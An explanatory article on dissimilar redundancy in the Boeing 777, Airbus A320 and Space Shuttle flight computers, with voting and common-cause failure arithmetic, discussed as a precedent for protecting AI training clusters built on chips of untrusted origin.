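# Dissimilar Redundancy in Aircraft and Defense Systems as a Precedent for Untrusted AI Hardware

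## What is dissimilar redundancy, and why consider it for AI chips?

Dissimilar redundancy is an engineering technique in which several units of different design do the same job, so that a mistake in one design does not make them all fail. Aircraft makers use it in flight-control computers, where a wrong command to a control surface can destroy the airplane. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the broader idea of redundancy as the presence of more than one independent means of performing a function.

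Companies train large AI models on thousands of accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic), usually of a single design. Most of these companies rely on another company to manufacture the chips, and they cannot open a finished chip to confirm that it contains only what it should. Here, an untrusted chip is one whose maker or supply chain the user cannot vouch for, though the chip itself may be sound. Aircraft makers and AI companies both have reason to worry about a flaw in every copy of a chip, but AI companies also have to worry that somebody put it there on purpose.

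### Voting among copies

A system with three copies of a computer can keep working when any one of them breaks down, if something compares their outputs and takes the majority answer or the middle value. This is called voting, and each complete computing path, with its own processor, is called a lane. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) calculated how much this arrangement improves reliability.

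Let q be the probability that one lane fails during some period, and suppose that lanes fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system goes wrong if exactly two lanes fail, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) because there are three ways to pick the pair, or if all three fail, which has probability q³. Adding the two gives

failure = 3q² − 2q³

With q = 0.001, a single lane fails 1,000 times in a million and the voted trio about 3 times in a million.

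Voting helps reliable units far more than unreliable ones, because the gain comes from squaring a small failure probability. If each unit has a 50% chance of failing, a trio is no better than one unit, and above 50% it is worse. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure, which gives it a 37% chance of finishing. Running three such computers and voting only between whole machines lowers that chance to about 31%. They instead divided the computer into modules and voted on each module separately. With 67 modules, and assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the voting circuitry at each module fails, the chance of finishing rose to 95%, using about 3.2 times the original hardware.

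*A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), written for NASA, distinguishes exact-match voting, which assumes that healthy lanes agree to the last bit, from voting by median or average, which only needs them to be close. With three lanes, the median tolerates one bad lane because the bad value is either the highest or lowest, and so is not selected, or falls between two good values and does no harm.

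Voting masks a wrong value after a lane has sent it. A fail-passive unit goes silent when it detects a fault, to avoid sending a wrong value at all. It is commonly built as a pair of processors that compare results and shut off their output when they disagree. This works only against faults that the unit can detect, and the comparing and switching machinery can itself cause problems. Butler notes that most of the trouble in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, came from defects in the logic that managed its redundancy, which could cause trouble without any physical failure.

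### Errors that every copy shares

The formula assumes that lanes fail independently, which is reasonable for a cracked solder joint but not for a design error. If three lanes use the same processor and it divides certain numbers wrongly, all three produce the same wrong quotient, so voting cannot detect the error. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate units fail together. Butler's examples include software bugs, logic errors in a processor, compiler errors, manufacturing defects and lightning, and he warns that such faults can overcome all available redundancy.

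The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. (They treat common-mode failures as a subcategory of common-cause failures; the distinction makes no difference to the arithmetic.) The model splits each unit's failures into a fraction β that strikes every unit at once and a remainder that strikes units separately. For a two-out-of-three system with small q this gives, to a good approximation,

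failure ≈ 3[(1 − β)q]² + βq

If q is again 0.001 and 1% of each unit's failures are shared, the independent part is 2.9 per million and the shared part is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 per million. The total is about 13 per million, more than four times the figure for independent lanes, and most of it comes from the shared 1%.

| Share of each unit's failures that strike all three | System failures per million (q = 0.001) |
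|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 8.0 |
| 1% | 12.9 |
| 5% | 52.7 |
| All | 1,000 (no better than one unit) |

Adding copies does not reduce failures from shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that their contribution stays the same however the system votes, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. If β is 1%, identical copies can reduce failures by at most a factor of 100 compared with a single unit. A designer who already has three copies gains more by making them less alike than by adding a fourth.

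Engineers often take β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, yields between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, though Rausand and Lundteigen find its scores somewhat arbitrary and unexplained. The 1% above is an illustrative value from that range, not a measurement of a flight computer or an AI chip. Using different designs removes some of the shared factors that can make units fail together (design, hardware and software) but leaves others, such as location and maintenance staff.

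### The target for airliners

Under US law (14 CFR 25.1309(b)), a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the airplane. In its guidance on the rule, the FAA defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may show compliance by other means. The FAA last revised the rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought the rule closer to its European equivalent, CS-25.

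The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the one-in-a-billion figure. The objective for all of an airplane's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. The calculation assumes, as a round number, that a large airplane has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them limits each condition to less than one accident in a billion hours.

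A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check the figure by running a computer and counting failures. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) faced this problem in *SIFT*, their design for a NASA aircraft computer whose processors took two-out-of-three votes on one another's results, and concluded that they would have to prove its reliability mathematically. The result of such a proof depends heavily on its assumptions about shared failures. For a system failure rate of one in a billion hours, the formulas above allow q, the chance of a lane failing in one hour, to be about 18 in a million if the lanes are fully independent. If 1% of failures are shared, q can be only about one in 10 million, a requirement some 180 times stricter.

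The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. It also asks applicants to assess design and manufacturing errors that could make several channels fail together. One way to address these errors is to use different processors. Another is development assurance, a disciplined program of checking requirements, design and implementation for errors, which the FAA accepts for systems too complex to test exhaustively.

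### Sabotage

The FAA's guidance leaves sabotage out of the external events that a safety analysis covers, but sabotage is a large part of the concern with AI chips. A hardware trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. A trojan that alters an occasional multiplication breaks integrity, which means that results are correct. One that shuts the chip down on a signal breaks availability, which means that the chip works when its owner needs it. One that leaks a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, breaks confidentiality.

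Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that trojans in GPUs or TPUs can enable model corruption, the extraction of information or the insertion of backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers). This claim is one sentence in a broad survey and relies on a 2021 review. They describe no case of a trojan in a shipped accelerator, so the survey supports treating the threat as plausible but doesn't help estimate how likely it is.

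The voting formula is also much less useful against an attacker. It treats q as a frequency, but an attacker chooses when the fault appears and may pick the most damaging moment. If the trojan is in the design, every copy of the chip has it and responds to the same trigger, so three chips protect no better than one (bottom row of the table). Voting does even less for confidentiality, because a chip can leak data while returning correct results that pass every vote.

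Reliability engineers have studied a similar problem. Wensley and colleagues required their clock synchronization method to work however a failing component behaved, even if its behavior seemed "unrealistically malicious". But they were concerned with accidental faults in one part, which are easier to handle than deliberate misbehavior by several parts from the same designer.

### What a training cluster looks like

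A training cluster is a large number of accelerators that a fast network joins into one machine. Training proceeds in steps. In the simplest setup, each accelerator holds a copy of the model, processes a different slice of the data, and computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would change the model's error. The accelerators then average their gradients over the network, in an operation called all-reduce, and apply the same update, so they begin the next step with identical weights. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers split it across several, which also exchange partial results within each step. Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia GPUs to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and later clusters are much bigger. Ordinary breakdowns are routine at this scale. If each of 16,000 chips had a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, about 16 would fail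 daily on average.

A cluster of thousands of identical chips has almost no redundancy of the kind voting needs, because each chip does different work and there is no second answer to compare with the first. In SIFT, a processor could write only to its own memory, and the other processors voted on what they read there before using it. All-reduce instead combines whatever each chip contributes without a vote, so one chip's wrong gradient reaches every copy of the weights at that step. Averaging dilutes the error, but a large enough one still has an effect. To use two-out-of-three voting on everything, the operator would have to do all the work three times and give up two-thirds of the cluster's useful capacity.

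Few companies design or manufacture AI chips. Nvidia is the dominant designer, and AMD, Google and Amazon, among others, also design accelerators. Most designers rely on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced accelerators, that is usually TSMC of Taiwan, and the main alternatives are Samsung and Intel. Two accelerators from rival designers may therefore come out of the same factory.

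### Three strategies

Someone who has to use chips of uncertain origin can compare the answers of different designs, inspect the chips, or control where they come from. The Boeing 777 uses the first strategy, running three different processors in parallel in its primary flight computers. The Pentagon, which depends on chips that it did not make, has tried the other two. TRUST, a program of its research agency DARPA, developed ways to inspect chips for malicious changes. The Trusted Foundry program gave military customers access to manufacturers that the government had vetted.

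TRUST's researchers were trying to tell whether a given chip had been tampered with, whereas Boeing's engineers used redundancy so that the 777 would keep flying even if one type of processor turned out to be wrong. The two are sometimes grouped together because both involve chips that nobody wants to rely on blindly.

Inspection fails when the test misses the change, and control of the source fails when an insider does the tampering or when no vetted factory can make the chip the customer needs. With different designs, the buyer never has to certify any single chip as clean. However, the buyer must pay for the same work at least twice, because it takes at least two answers to notice an error and three to outvote it. The beta calculation suggests that the benefit depends on how much the designs still have in common.

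## How does the Boeing 777's flight computer use three different processors?

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, and each contains three lanes that use three different processors. All nine lanes run the same program and calculate the same commands for the airplane's control surfaces.

The 777 entered service with United Airlines in June 1995. It was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, meaning that electrical signals rather than steel cables carry most of the pilot's commands to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. GEC-Avionics, a British company now part of BAE Systems, built the flight computers. Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh described their design in papers published in 1996, 1998 and 2001.

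Boeing tripled every hardware resource the system needs: computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. In *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, Yeh (1998) writes that the numerical safety requirements make this necessary, but that redundancy is reliable only if the system can contain hardware faults. He therefore treats fail-passive electronics as a necessary building block. He also says that designers must consider generic errors, which are flaws present in every copy of a unit.

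### Nine lanes in three boxes

The 777's left, center and right flight computers each contain three lanes, one with an AMD 29050 processor, one with a Motorola 68040 and one with an Intel 80486. According to Flight International, each lane also has its own power supply and its own interface to the airplane's data buses, the shared wires over which the computers communicate. The three computers have the same part number, so one type of spare fits all three positions.

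Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes "identical". They all calculate the same control laws (the rules that turn a pilot's input into control-surface movements), but their hardware differs. Pilgrim (2002), in *Boeing 777*, an online post by an engineer at BAE Systems, says that the program runs on "three different targets", meaning three kinds of processor.

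The lanes also use different compilers. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for a particular processor, and it can introduce an error into a correct program. Garlington, an engineer writing from a Lockheed address, recalled from conference material that the flight computers used one source program and three compilers, in the online discussion *Ada / Boeing 777* (Timberlake, Rowe and Garlington, 1996). If so, an error in one compiler would affect one lane in each computer.

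If Boeing had built one computer entirely from AMD chips, another from Motorola chips and another from Intel chips, all three lanes in the Intel computer would share any flaw in the Intel design. If that flaw caused wrong results under certain conditions, the lanes would agree on the wrong answer, and comparing them would not reveal the error. The other two computers would have to outvote the Intel computer, effectively leaving the airplane with two computers.

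Each computer has one lane of each processor type, so a flaw in the Intel processor makes one lane disagree with the other two. Each computer can then shut off its Intel lane and continue operating normally on the remaining two. The airplane loses three of its nine lanes but keeps all three computers.

### Command, standby and monitor

At any moment, one lane in each computer has the command role (Bartley calls it the "master" lane) and is the only one that sends the computer's output to the rest of the airplane. A second lane is on standby to take over command, and the third is a monitor. All three perform the full calculation continuously, so the standby and monitor lanes can compare the command lane's output with their own.

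The computers communicate over three ARINC 629 buses, also named left, center and right. Each bus is a pair of twisted wires that carries data in both directions among all the units connected to it. Each flight computer receives data from all three buses but transmits on only one.

This restriction limits the damage from a computer that fails by transmitting constantly or sending garbage. Such a computer could block its bus for every other unit on it. If it could transmit on all three buses, one fault could cut off all communication between the flight computers and the actuators. Because it can transmit on only one, the other two computers still have working buses.

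### From the pilot's hand to the elevator

The four actuator control electronics units (ACEs) connect the flight computers to the airplane by reading the pilot's controls and driving the actuators. In the example below, the pilot pulls back on the control column to raise the nose. The numbers are illustrative, but the sequence follows accounts by Yeh and Bartley.

1. Transducers, which are sensors that convert movement into electrical signals, measure the position of the column.
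2. The ACEs read the transducers, convert the readings into digital values and transmit them over the buses.
3. All nine lanes calculate how far the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, should move. At low speed, the control laws treat the pull as a request for a certain rate of pitch. At high speed, they treat it mainly as a request for a certain acceleration. The lanes add any automatic corrections to the pilot's command.
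4. The command lane in each computer transmits its result. Say the left computer proposes 4.9 degrees of elevator, the center 5.0 and the right 5.1.
5. Each computer reads the other two proposals, selects the middle value, 5.0, and transmits it to the ACEs as its final command.
6. The ACEs turn the command into analog signals for the hydraulic actuators. They compare each actuator's measured position with the command and adjust the signal until the two match.

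The ACEs also report the surface positions to the flight computers, which use them in later calculations. Because every computer selects from the same three proposals, the ACEs should receive the same command from each. A faulty unit that sent different values to different receivers (a Byzantine fault) would undermine that assumption.

Identical commands still do not produce identical movements. Each elevator has two actuators, and small differences in their sensors, electronics and installation make them push toward slightly different positions, which would twist the elevator if uncorrected. Bartley explains that pressure sensors in the actuators measure this opposing force, and the flight computers adjust each actuator's command slightly to remove it.

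### When one lane is wrong

Suppose the command lane in the left computer breaks and calculates 12.0 degrees instead of 4.9. The three proposals are now 12.0, 5.0 and 5.1, and the middle value is 5.1. The elevator moves a tenth of a degree further than it would have, and the airplane flies normally. The vote masks the error before any computer identifies the faulty lane.

The left computer identifies the faulty lane by comparing the outputs of its three lanes. The other two lanes have both calculated about 4.9 degrees, so the computer treats the command lane as failed and shuts it off. The standby lane takes over. If the remaining two lanes later disagree, neither has a majority, and the whole computer shuts down.

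A different fault could corrupt the final command even if the calculation is correct. For example, the command lane might propose 4.9 degrees, receive the other proposals correctly, and then send 12.0 degrees to the ACEs. Middle-value selection cannot remove this error because the error occurs after the selection. The other lanes must therefore also check the command that the command lane sends, and shut that lane off if the command is wrong.

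Now suppose that a design fault in the AMD 29050 makes every AMD lane calculate 12.0 degrees. If AMD lanes had the command role in all three computers, all three would propose 12.0 degrees, and the vote between computers would select that value. The comparison inside each computer would still catch the error, because the Motorola and Intel lanes don't share the fault and would both have calculated about 5 degrees.

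If two of the three processor types made the same error, the two wrong lanes in each computer would outvote the correct one. If all three types calculated the same wrong value, perhaps because the program was wrong, the lanes would agree and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

Another computer on the 777 uses a simpler check that does not cover design errors. The Airplane Information Management System (AIMS), built by Honeywell, runs functions including the cockpit displays and flight management. According to Aviation Today, each of the original AIMS processing modules contained two AMD 29050s doing the same work. The module compared them continuously and halted its output if they differed. AIMS passes some data to the flight computers, including data from the flap and slat electronics, so a flaw in the 29050 could corrupt an input to all nine lanes as well as the calculations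 of the three lanes that use that processor. Air data and inertial measurements reach the flight computers by a more direct path.

Designers must also decide how much disagreement to allow between lanes. Different processors may round numbers differently or finish their calculations at slightly different times, so requiring exact matches could shut off healthy lanes, which aviation engineers call a nuisance disconnect. A looser check avoids this but lets small errors through. Bartley gives an example from the three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The flight computers use the middle reading. If one altimeter fails and the other two then differ by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both.

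Spare lanes also help airlines keep to their schedules. Flight International reports that an airline can operate a 777 indefinitely with one of the nine lanes failed. According to Bartley, the plane can keep flying for 10 days with two failed lanes, if they are in different computers, and for one day with an entire flight computer out of service.

### Direct mode

Pilots can also fly the airplane through the ACEs without the flight computers. In direct mode, each ACE stops processing the flight computers' digital commands and drives the actuators according to the positions of the pilots' controls. The ACEs are mainly analog, so this path does not rely on the large program that calculates the control laws.

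The system enters direct mode automatically if all three flight computers or the flight-control buses fail, or after certain failures inside the ACEs. The pilot can also select it with a switch on the overhead panel. In direct mode the airplane loses envelope protection, the function that makes the controls harder to move as the airplane approaches limits such as a steep bank. Bartley says that the airplane handles much as it does in secondary mode, an intermediate setting in which the flight computers still calculate commands but with fewer functions. The system enters secondary mode after the loss of all air data, for example.

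Direct mode is the 777's main protection against an error in the program that all nine lanes share, but such an error might not trigger it. The system switches to direct mode automatically only when it detects a failure. If all the lanes calculated the same plausible but wrong command, the system would detect no disagreement, and the pilots would have to recognize the problem and switch to direct mode themselves.

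The ACEs also have a common-mode weakness, because all four are identical and both the normal path and direct mode pass through them. Boeing limits the effect of a single ACE failure by spreading the control surfaces among the four. If one actuator on an elevator stops responding to commands, its ACE puts it into a damped state that lets the other actuator move the surface. The pilot would notice little difference in handling after losing one ACE, but a design error that disabled all four would be much more serious.

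For that case, the airplane keeps a few mechanical controls. Cables connect the control wheel to two of the spoiler panels on the wings, and a mechanical link lets the pilot adjust the horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface that holds the elevators. The Seattle Times investigation *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that these cables would let the pilot glide straight and level during a complete electrical failure until power returned.

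### The plan for three separate programs

Boeing planned for the 777's lanes to run three independently written programs but abandoned the plan during development. Many people still believe the lanes run separate programs.

According to The Seattle Times, Boeing initially assigned three separate teams at GEC-Avionics to write the flight-control software. The purpose was to make it unlikely that a bug in one program would appear in the other two, which could then outvote it. Pilgrim says the three languages were originally going to be C, Ada and PL/M. By 2002 his company was using a subset of Ada on all three processors.

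The Seattle Times describes the plan as one program for each computer, which is hard to reconcile with the three computers sharing a part number. One program for each type of lane would fit the final hardware better and match the choice of three languages for three processors. The newspaper may have simplified the arrangement, or the plan may have changed.

The evidence about why Boeing dropped the plan is less direct. A source close to GEC-Avionics told The Seattle Times that the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specifications, which slowed development until Boeing chose to have one team write a single program. Ian Ward, an engineer in the discussion among Timberlake and colleagues, described a *Byte* magazine article second-hand. He said that the C and PL/M projects had stopped after 18 months and their staff had become testers on the Ada project. He did not believe the article's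 explanation that experts needed to work together. He also said the article had used the phrase "nuisance disconnects" about the parallel projects. Ward was unsure what the phrase meant, but it may refer to false alarms caused by differences between the programs when engineers compared their results.

These accounts agree on the result, and delay is the best-supported explanation. The questions about the specification may also have weakened the case for separate teams. Separate teams can catch one another's coding mistakes, but each answer Boeing gave to all three could introduce a shared mistake, because they would all rely on its interpretation. If Boeing answered only the team that asked, the programs might behave differently for reasons unrelated to bugs.

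A single language also suited Boeing's wider policy. Pehrson, who managed embedded software engineering for Boeing's commercial airplanes, explains in *Software Development for the Boeing 777* that the company had chosen Ada as its standard language for airborne systems before the program began. He argues that a standard language allows development tools that would be difficult or impossible to build for a mixture of languages. Boeing still allowed C and other languages where Ada would have created more risk than benefit. Pehrson found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

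Development was difficult even with a single program. The Seattle Times reports that after GEC wrote the code, Boeing could not run all three flight computers together without crashing the data bus. In the spring of 1994, GEC still could not keep all three running for long. The final software arrived in April 1995, 11 months after Boeing had originally promised it and four weeks before the first airplane went to United.

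After Boeing abandoned the separate programs, it relied more on careful development and testing to protect against software errors, with direct mode as a backup. Mike DeWalt, then the FAA's national software expert, told The Seattle Times that he could confirm Boeing had followed the agency's procedures, but added, "To say the software is safe, I cannot tell you that."

### What the lanes share

The processors and compilers differ, so an error in one of them should affect only one lane in each computer, but errors elsewhere can affect all nine lanes.

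| Part of the system | Same or different across the lanes | How far a design error could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Three designs | One lane in each computer |
| Ada compiler | Three compilers | One lane in each computer |
| Source code | One program | All nine lanes |
| Supplier | GEC-Avionics | All nine lanes |
| Specification | Written by Boeing | All nine lanes |
| Data bus | Three buses, one ARINC 629 standard | All nine lanes and the ACEs |

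*Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (Norris, 1995) puts the shared program at about 132,000 lines of Ada in each flight computer. Different processors and compilers give some protection even when the source code is the same. For example, an instruction might expose a flaw in one processor and not in the others. But if the code specifies the wrong calculation, all the processors will produce the same wrong result.

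An incident during flight testing shows how this can happen. The Seattle Times reports that GEC programmed the flight computers to compare the rudder's measured position with its commanded position, and to shut down rudder control if the two differed significantly. On several early flights, the measured position was about 2 degrees beyond the commanded one, and the computers shut down all rudder control. The programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved. The engineers fixed the problem by increasing the allowed difference.

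The processors worked in this case, but their program contained a bad assumption about the airplane. A fourth processor design running the same program would have made the same decision. Three separate teams might have chosen different limits, and the lanes might then have disagreed. But the teams could also have made the same mistake if Boeing's specification had left out the flexing of the tail.

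The specification was itself a large source of possible errors, which using different processors does not remove. Pehrson says that Boeing wrote detailed requirements documents for each of the 777's systems, ranging from about 100 pages to more than 10,000. It also kept a database of the more than 40,000 digital items and 3,000 analog signals that the systems exchanged. In the first two months, analysis of the database found more than 50,000 discrepancies, which Boeing's engineers reduced to 3,000 in the next two months. These figures cover the whole airplane, not just the flight computers, but they give some idea of how many mistakes can exist before anyone writes code.

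The three data buses also share a standard, ARINC 629. Having three sets of wires guards against a broken wire or a faulty transmitter, but a flaw in the standard could affect every bus, although direct mode lets the ACEs control the airplane without them. The standard was also new. The Seattle Times reports that one of the chips needed to connect to it overheated in early versions, and that another worked most of the time when it came from one supplier but only sporadically when it came from an alternate. Buying the same part from a second company can therefore introduce faults as well as reduce dependence on one supplier.

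The lanes also share sensor data, so one wrong measurement can lead them all to compute the same wrong command. In 2005, wrong acceleration data misled the flight computers of a Malaysia Airlines 777.

### Did the chips come from three factories?

The three processors probably came from different factories, because AMD, Motorola and Intel each designed processors and ran their own chip factories in the early 1990s. This is an inference, since Bartley, Norris and The Seattle Times do not say which factories made the chips in the flight computers.

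The 777's designers mainly wanted to prevent a flaw in one processor design from defeating all the lanes, and three different designs would have been enough for that. Each vendor made its own chips, so if the factories were separate, using three vendors would also have given some protection against a manufacturing defect or tampering at one factory.

The name on a chip does not always identify the origin of its design. Aviation Today reports that when Honeywell upgraded AIMS, it bought the intellectual property rights to the AMD 29050 and built that processor's function into its own chip. The old and new AIMS computers therefore used chips from different companies with a common design ancestry. The same upgrade program gave newly built 777s new flight computers, so this section describes the processors in the original design.

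Rival AI accelerators are often made in the same factory, so a buyer who wanted the separation the 777 probably had would need to check who manufactured each chip as well as who designed it.

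## How do Airbus and the Space Shuttle use different designs, and what has gone wrong in service?

Airbus airliners carry two types of flight computer with different processors and programs, and each computer contains two lanes that check each other. The Space Shuttle carried five copies of one computer. Four ran the same program, and the fifth ran a backup program that a different company had written. The Boeing 777 runs one program on three kinds of processor.

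On at least two Airbus flights, a fault disabled every computer of the main type, and computers of the other type took over. Different designs helped much less when the computers received wrong sensor data.

### A command lane and a monitor lane

The A320, which entered service in 1988, uses two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) to control its elevators, ailerons and spoilers. These computers drive the actuators themselves, without separate actuator electronics like the 777's. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, write that all five computers are active at once and that the airplane can fly safely on any one of them. The three worked at Aerospatiale, the French company that designed the system.

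A partition divides each computer into two lanes, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and program. The command lane calculates an order and sends it to the actuator. The monitor lane calculates where the control surface should be and compares that with the surface's measured position. If the lanes' results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, relays disconnect the computer and another takes over.

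When a computer has only two lanes and they disagree, a majority vote cannot identify the faulty one, so both must stop sending output. A 777 flight computer does the same when its last two lanes disagree. On the A320, the other computers are already running and can take over almost immediately.

As on the 777, the limits must be loose enough to keep healthy computers connected, so engineers must assess how the small or brief errors that get through would affect the airplane's handling and structure. A monitor lane can also fail with no visible effect until the command lane fails too. The computers test themselves for such hidden failures when the airplane is powered up, at least once a day.

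*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 conference paper by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the order in which computers take over pitch control on the A340-600, a later and larger model. One primary computer normally controls pitch. If it fails, another primary computer takes over, followed by a secondary computer, which is of a different type, and then another secondary computer. Three of these computers would meet the safety objectives, but Airbus added a fourth so that airlines could take off with one already broken.

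### Two types of computer

If a computer's command and monitor lanes share an error, they may agree on a wrong order and drive a control surface to an extreme position, called a runaway. If all the computers share an error, they may disconnect at once. Briere and colleagues explain that Airbus uses different programs in the two lanes to guard against a runaway, and different types of computer to guard against a total shutdown. The A320 therefore has four flight-control programs, one for each lane of each type of computer.

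The lanes within a computer differ less than the computers do from one another. According to Traverse and colleagues, the command and monitor lanes have basically the same hardware design but different software, so a flaw in the processor could affect both. If the two programs triggered the flaw at different moments or in different ways, the lanes would disagree and the computer would disconnect. But if both lanes produced the same wrong order, the computer would keep sending it, because the computers do not vote on one another's orders. The 777 protects better against this error because each of its computers compares three different processors.

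On the A320, Thomson-CSF produced the ELAC around the Motorola 68010 processor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale produced the SEC around the Intel 80186. Different teams designed and manufactured the two computers, which also had different internal architectures and functional specifications. To make them more different, Airbus put the more sophisticated control laws only in the ELAC. The SEC uses direct laws, which move a control surface in proportion to the pilot's stick movement. Traverse and colleagues argue that this simplicity also makes the SEC more robust.

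By giving its teams different specifications, Airbus may have avoided the stream of questions that Boeing's separate software teams raised. The Airbus teams were building computers with different jobs, so they had less need for identical answers. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review by researchers at Britain's defense science laboratory, cites a 1988 paper by Yeh that reports the same problem with questions from separate teams on the 7J7, an earlier Boeing design that never went into production.

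But the A320 teams were not completely separate. Aerospatiale designed the overall system and also helped produce one of the two computers. Its engineers wrote specifications in a graphical notation called SAO, and most of the software specification was a direct copy of the functional one. Copying avoided translation errors, but it also meant that a programmer could reproduce an engineer's mistake.

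The differences between the primary and secondary computers vary from one Airbus model to the next. *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016) lists an Intel 80386 in the primary computers of the A330 and A340 and an Intel 80286 in their secondary computers. One group within Airbus produced both types of computer. Because the two processors belong to the same Intel family, they offer weaker protection against a shared design error than the A320's pair. The software differed more, since a tool generated the primary computers' code and programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. The A380 uses a PowerPC processor in one type and a SHARC, a signal-processing chip, in the other.

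Suppliers can also merge after the airplane enters service. Thomson-CSF and SFENA are both now part of Thales, which lists both the ELAC and the SEC among its products. One company now maintains computers that originally came from competitors, although the merger did not make the old designs more alike.

Traverse and colleagues describe a similar problem with electronic components. So few suppliers remain that two teams choosing parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus used to rely on the teams' independent choices being different, which Traverse and colleagues call "random" dissimilarity. The two teams now meet and agree to use different parts, giving up some of their independence to make sure that the hardware differs.

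The A320's last-resort backup is a mechanical connection to the rudder and horizontal stabilizer, which lets the crew keep flying while they try to restore the computers. The A380's backup is electrical. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the slides of an earlier talk, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004) state that the backup does not count toward certification, so the computers have to meet the safety target without it. Airbus also treats dissimilar software as an extra precaution that does not excuse less careful programming.

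In their 2006 paper, Traverse and colleagues also suggest that these defenses give valuable protection against malicious faults, on top of ordinary security measures, but they report no test of that claim. Some of the defenses, such as having a different computer ready to take over, would plausibly help, but the paper analyzes accidents and mistakes.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA wanted the Shuttle to keep full capability after one failure and to return safely after a second. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981), by the deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explains that voting needs three computers, so the Shuttle needed four to continue voting after one failed. The remaining three could then identify another failed computer by two-out-of-three voting, according to United Space Alliance (2007), the contractor that ran Shuttle operations.

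The four computers were identical IBM machines, and during launch and reentry they ran the same program in step. At certain points in the program, each computer stopped, signaled that it was ready and waited for the others. If one did not respond in time, the others declared it failed and continued without it. All four read the same sensor data, and their results matched bit for bit.

This arrangement protected the Shuttle from a broken computer but not from an error in the program. Garman writes that the project could not accept the possibility of one bug disabling four otherwise healthy computers at once. In 1976, NASA decided to load different software into the fifth computer. IBM wrote the primary program in Houston, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, wrote the backup in California.

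The two programs still used the same requirements, programming language (HAL/S), compiler and kind of computer, so a missing requirement, a compiler error or a processor flaw could have affected both. They had different operating systems, and the backup was much simpler and covered only the critical phases of a flight.

The backup program received the data that the primary computers requested from the sensors, so that it would be ready to take over. It took over only when an astronaut pressed a button on the hand controller, and there was no way to switch back. The crew had to decide quickly, because the backup's information soon went out of date if the primary computers stopped requesting data.

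| | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs | Processors and compilers of the three lanes in each computer | Processor, supplier and specification of the two computer types; program in each lane | Program and operating system of the fifth computer, and the company that wrote them |
| What is shared | Source program, specification, sensors | Hardware design of the two lanes in a computer; sensors | Computer hardware, requirements, language, compiler, sensors |
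| What takes over | Another lane, then the other flight computers, then direct mode | Another computer of either type, then mechanical links | The remaining primary computers, then the fifth if the crew selects it |

### The delayed launch of 1981

On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, the crew and technicians turned on the backup system. It could not synchronize with the four primary computers, which had been running without apparent trouble for almost 30 hours.

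Garman traces the problem to when engineers switched on the first primary computer. Its program needed the current time to choose when its repeating tasks would start. If each computer read a clock, they would get slightly different values, so the program normally used the time of the next entry in a queue of scheduled tasks. The first computer to start was supposed to find this queue empty and use its clock instead.

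About two years before the launch, programmers made a change that caused a shared routine to put an entry in the queue before this calculation. The entry was close enough to the current time to do no harm. A year later, they lengthened a delay in that routine to fix an unrelated problem, which moved the entry further into the future. From then on, there was a 1 in 67 chance at each startup that the calculated start time would appear to have already passed. If that happened, the operating system would run nearly all the repeating tasks one cycle late.

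A few tasks kept their original timing, including the one that collected commands from Mission Control. Their requests for data seemed to the backup program to come a cycle early. Rockwell had designed the backup to ignore any data bus carrying unexpected requests, so that a failing primary system could not corrupt it. The backup therefore ignored two of the four groups of critical buses. NASA had tried to launch the Shuttle on April 10. It restarted the computers that night, which cleared the error, and the Shuttle lifted off on April 12.

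The fault was in the primary program's startup logic. It came from changes to the code, not from a requirement, and the sensors and hardware worked. Voting could not reveal the fault because all four computers had the same timing. The dissimilar backup program exposed it, but the dissimilarity also delayed the launch. Garman says the bug was not critical to flight, and it did harm only because two very different programs had to work in step.

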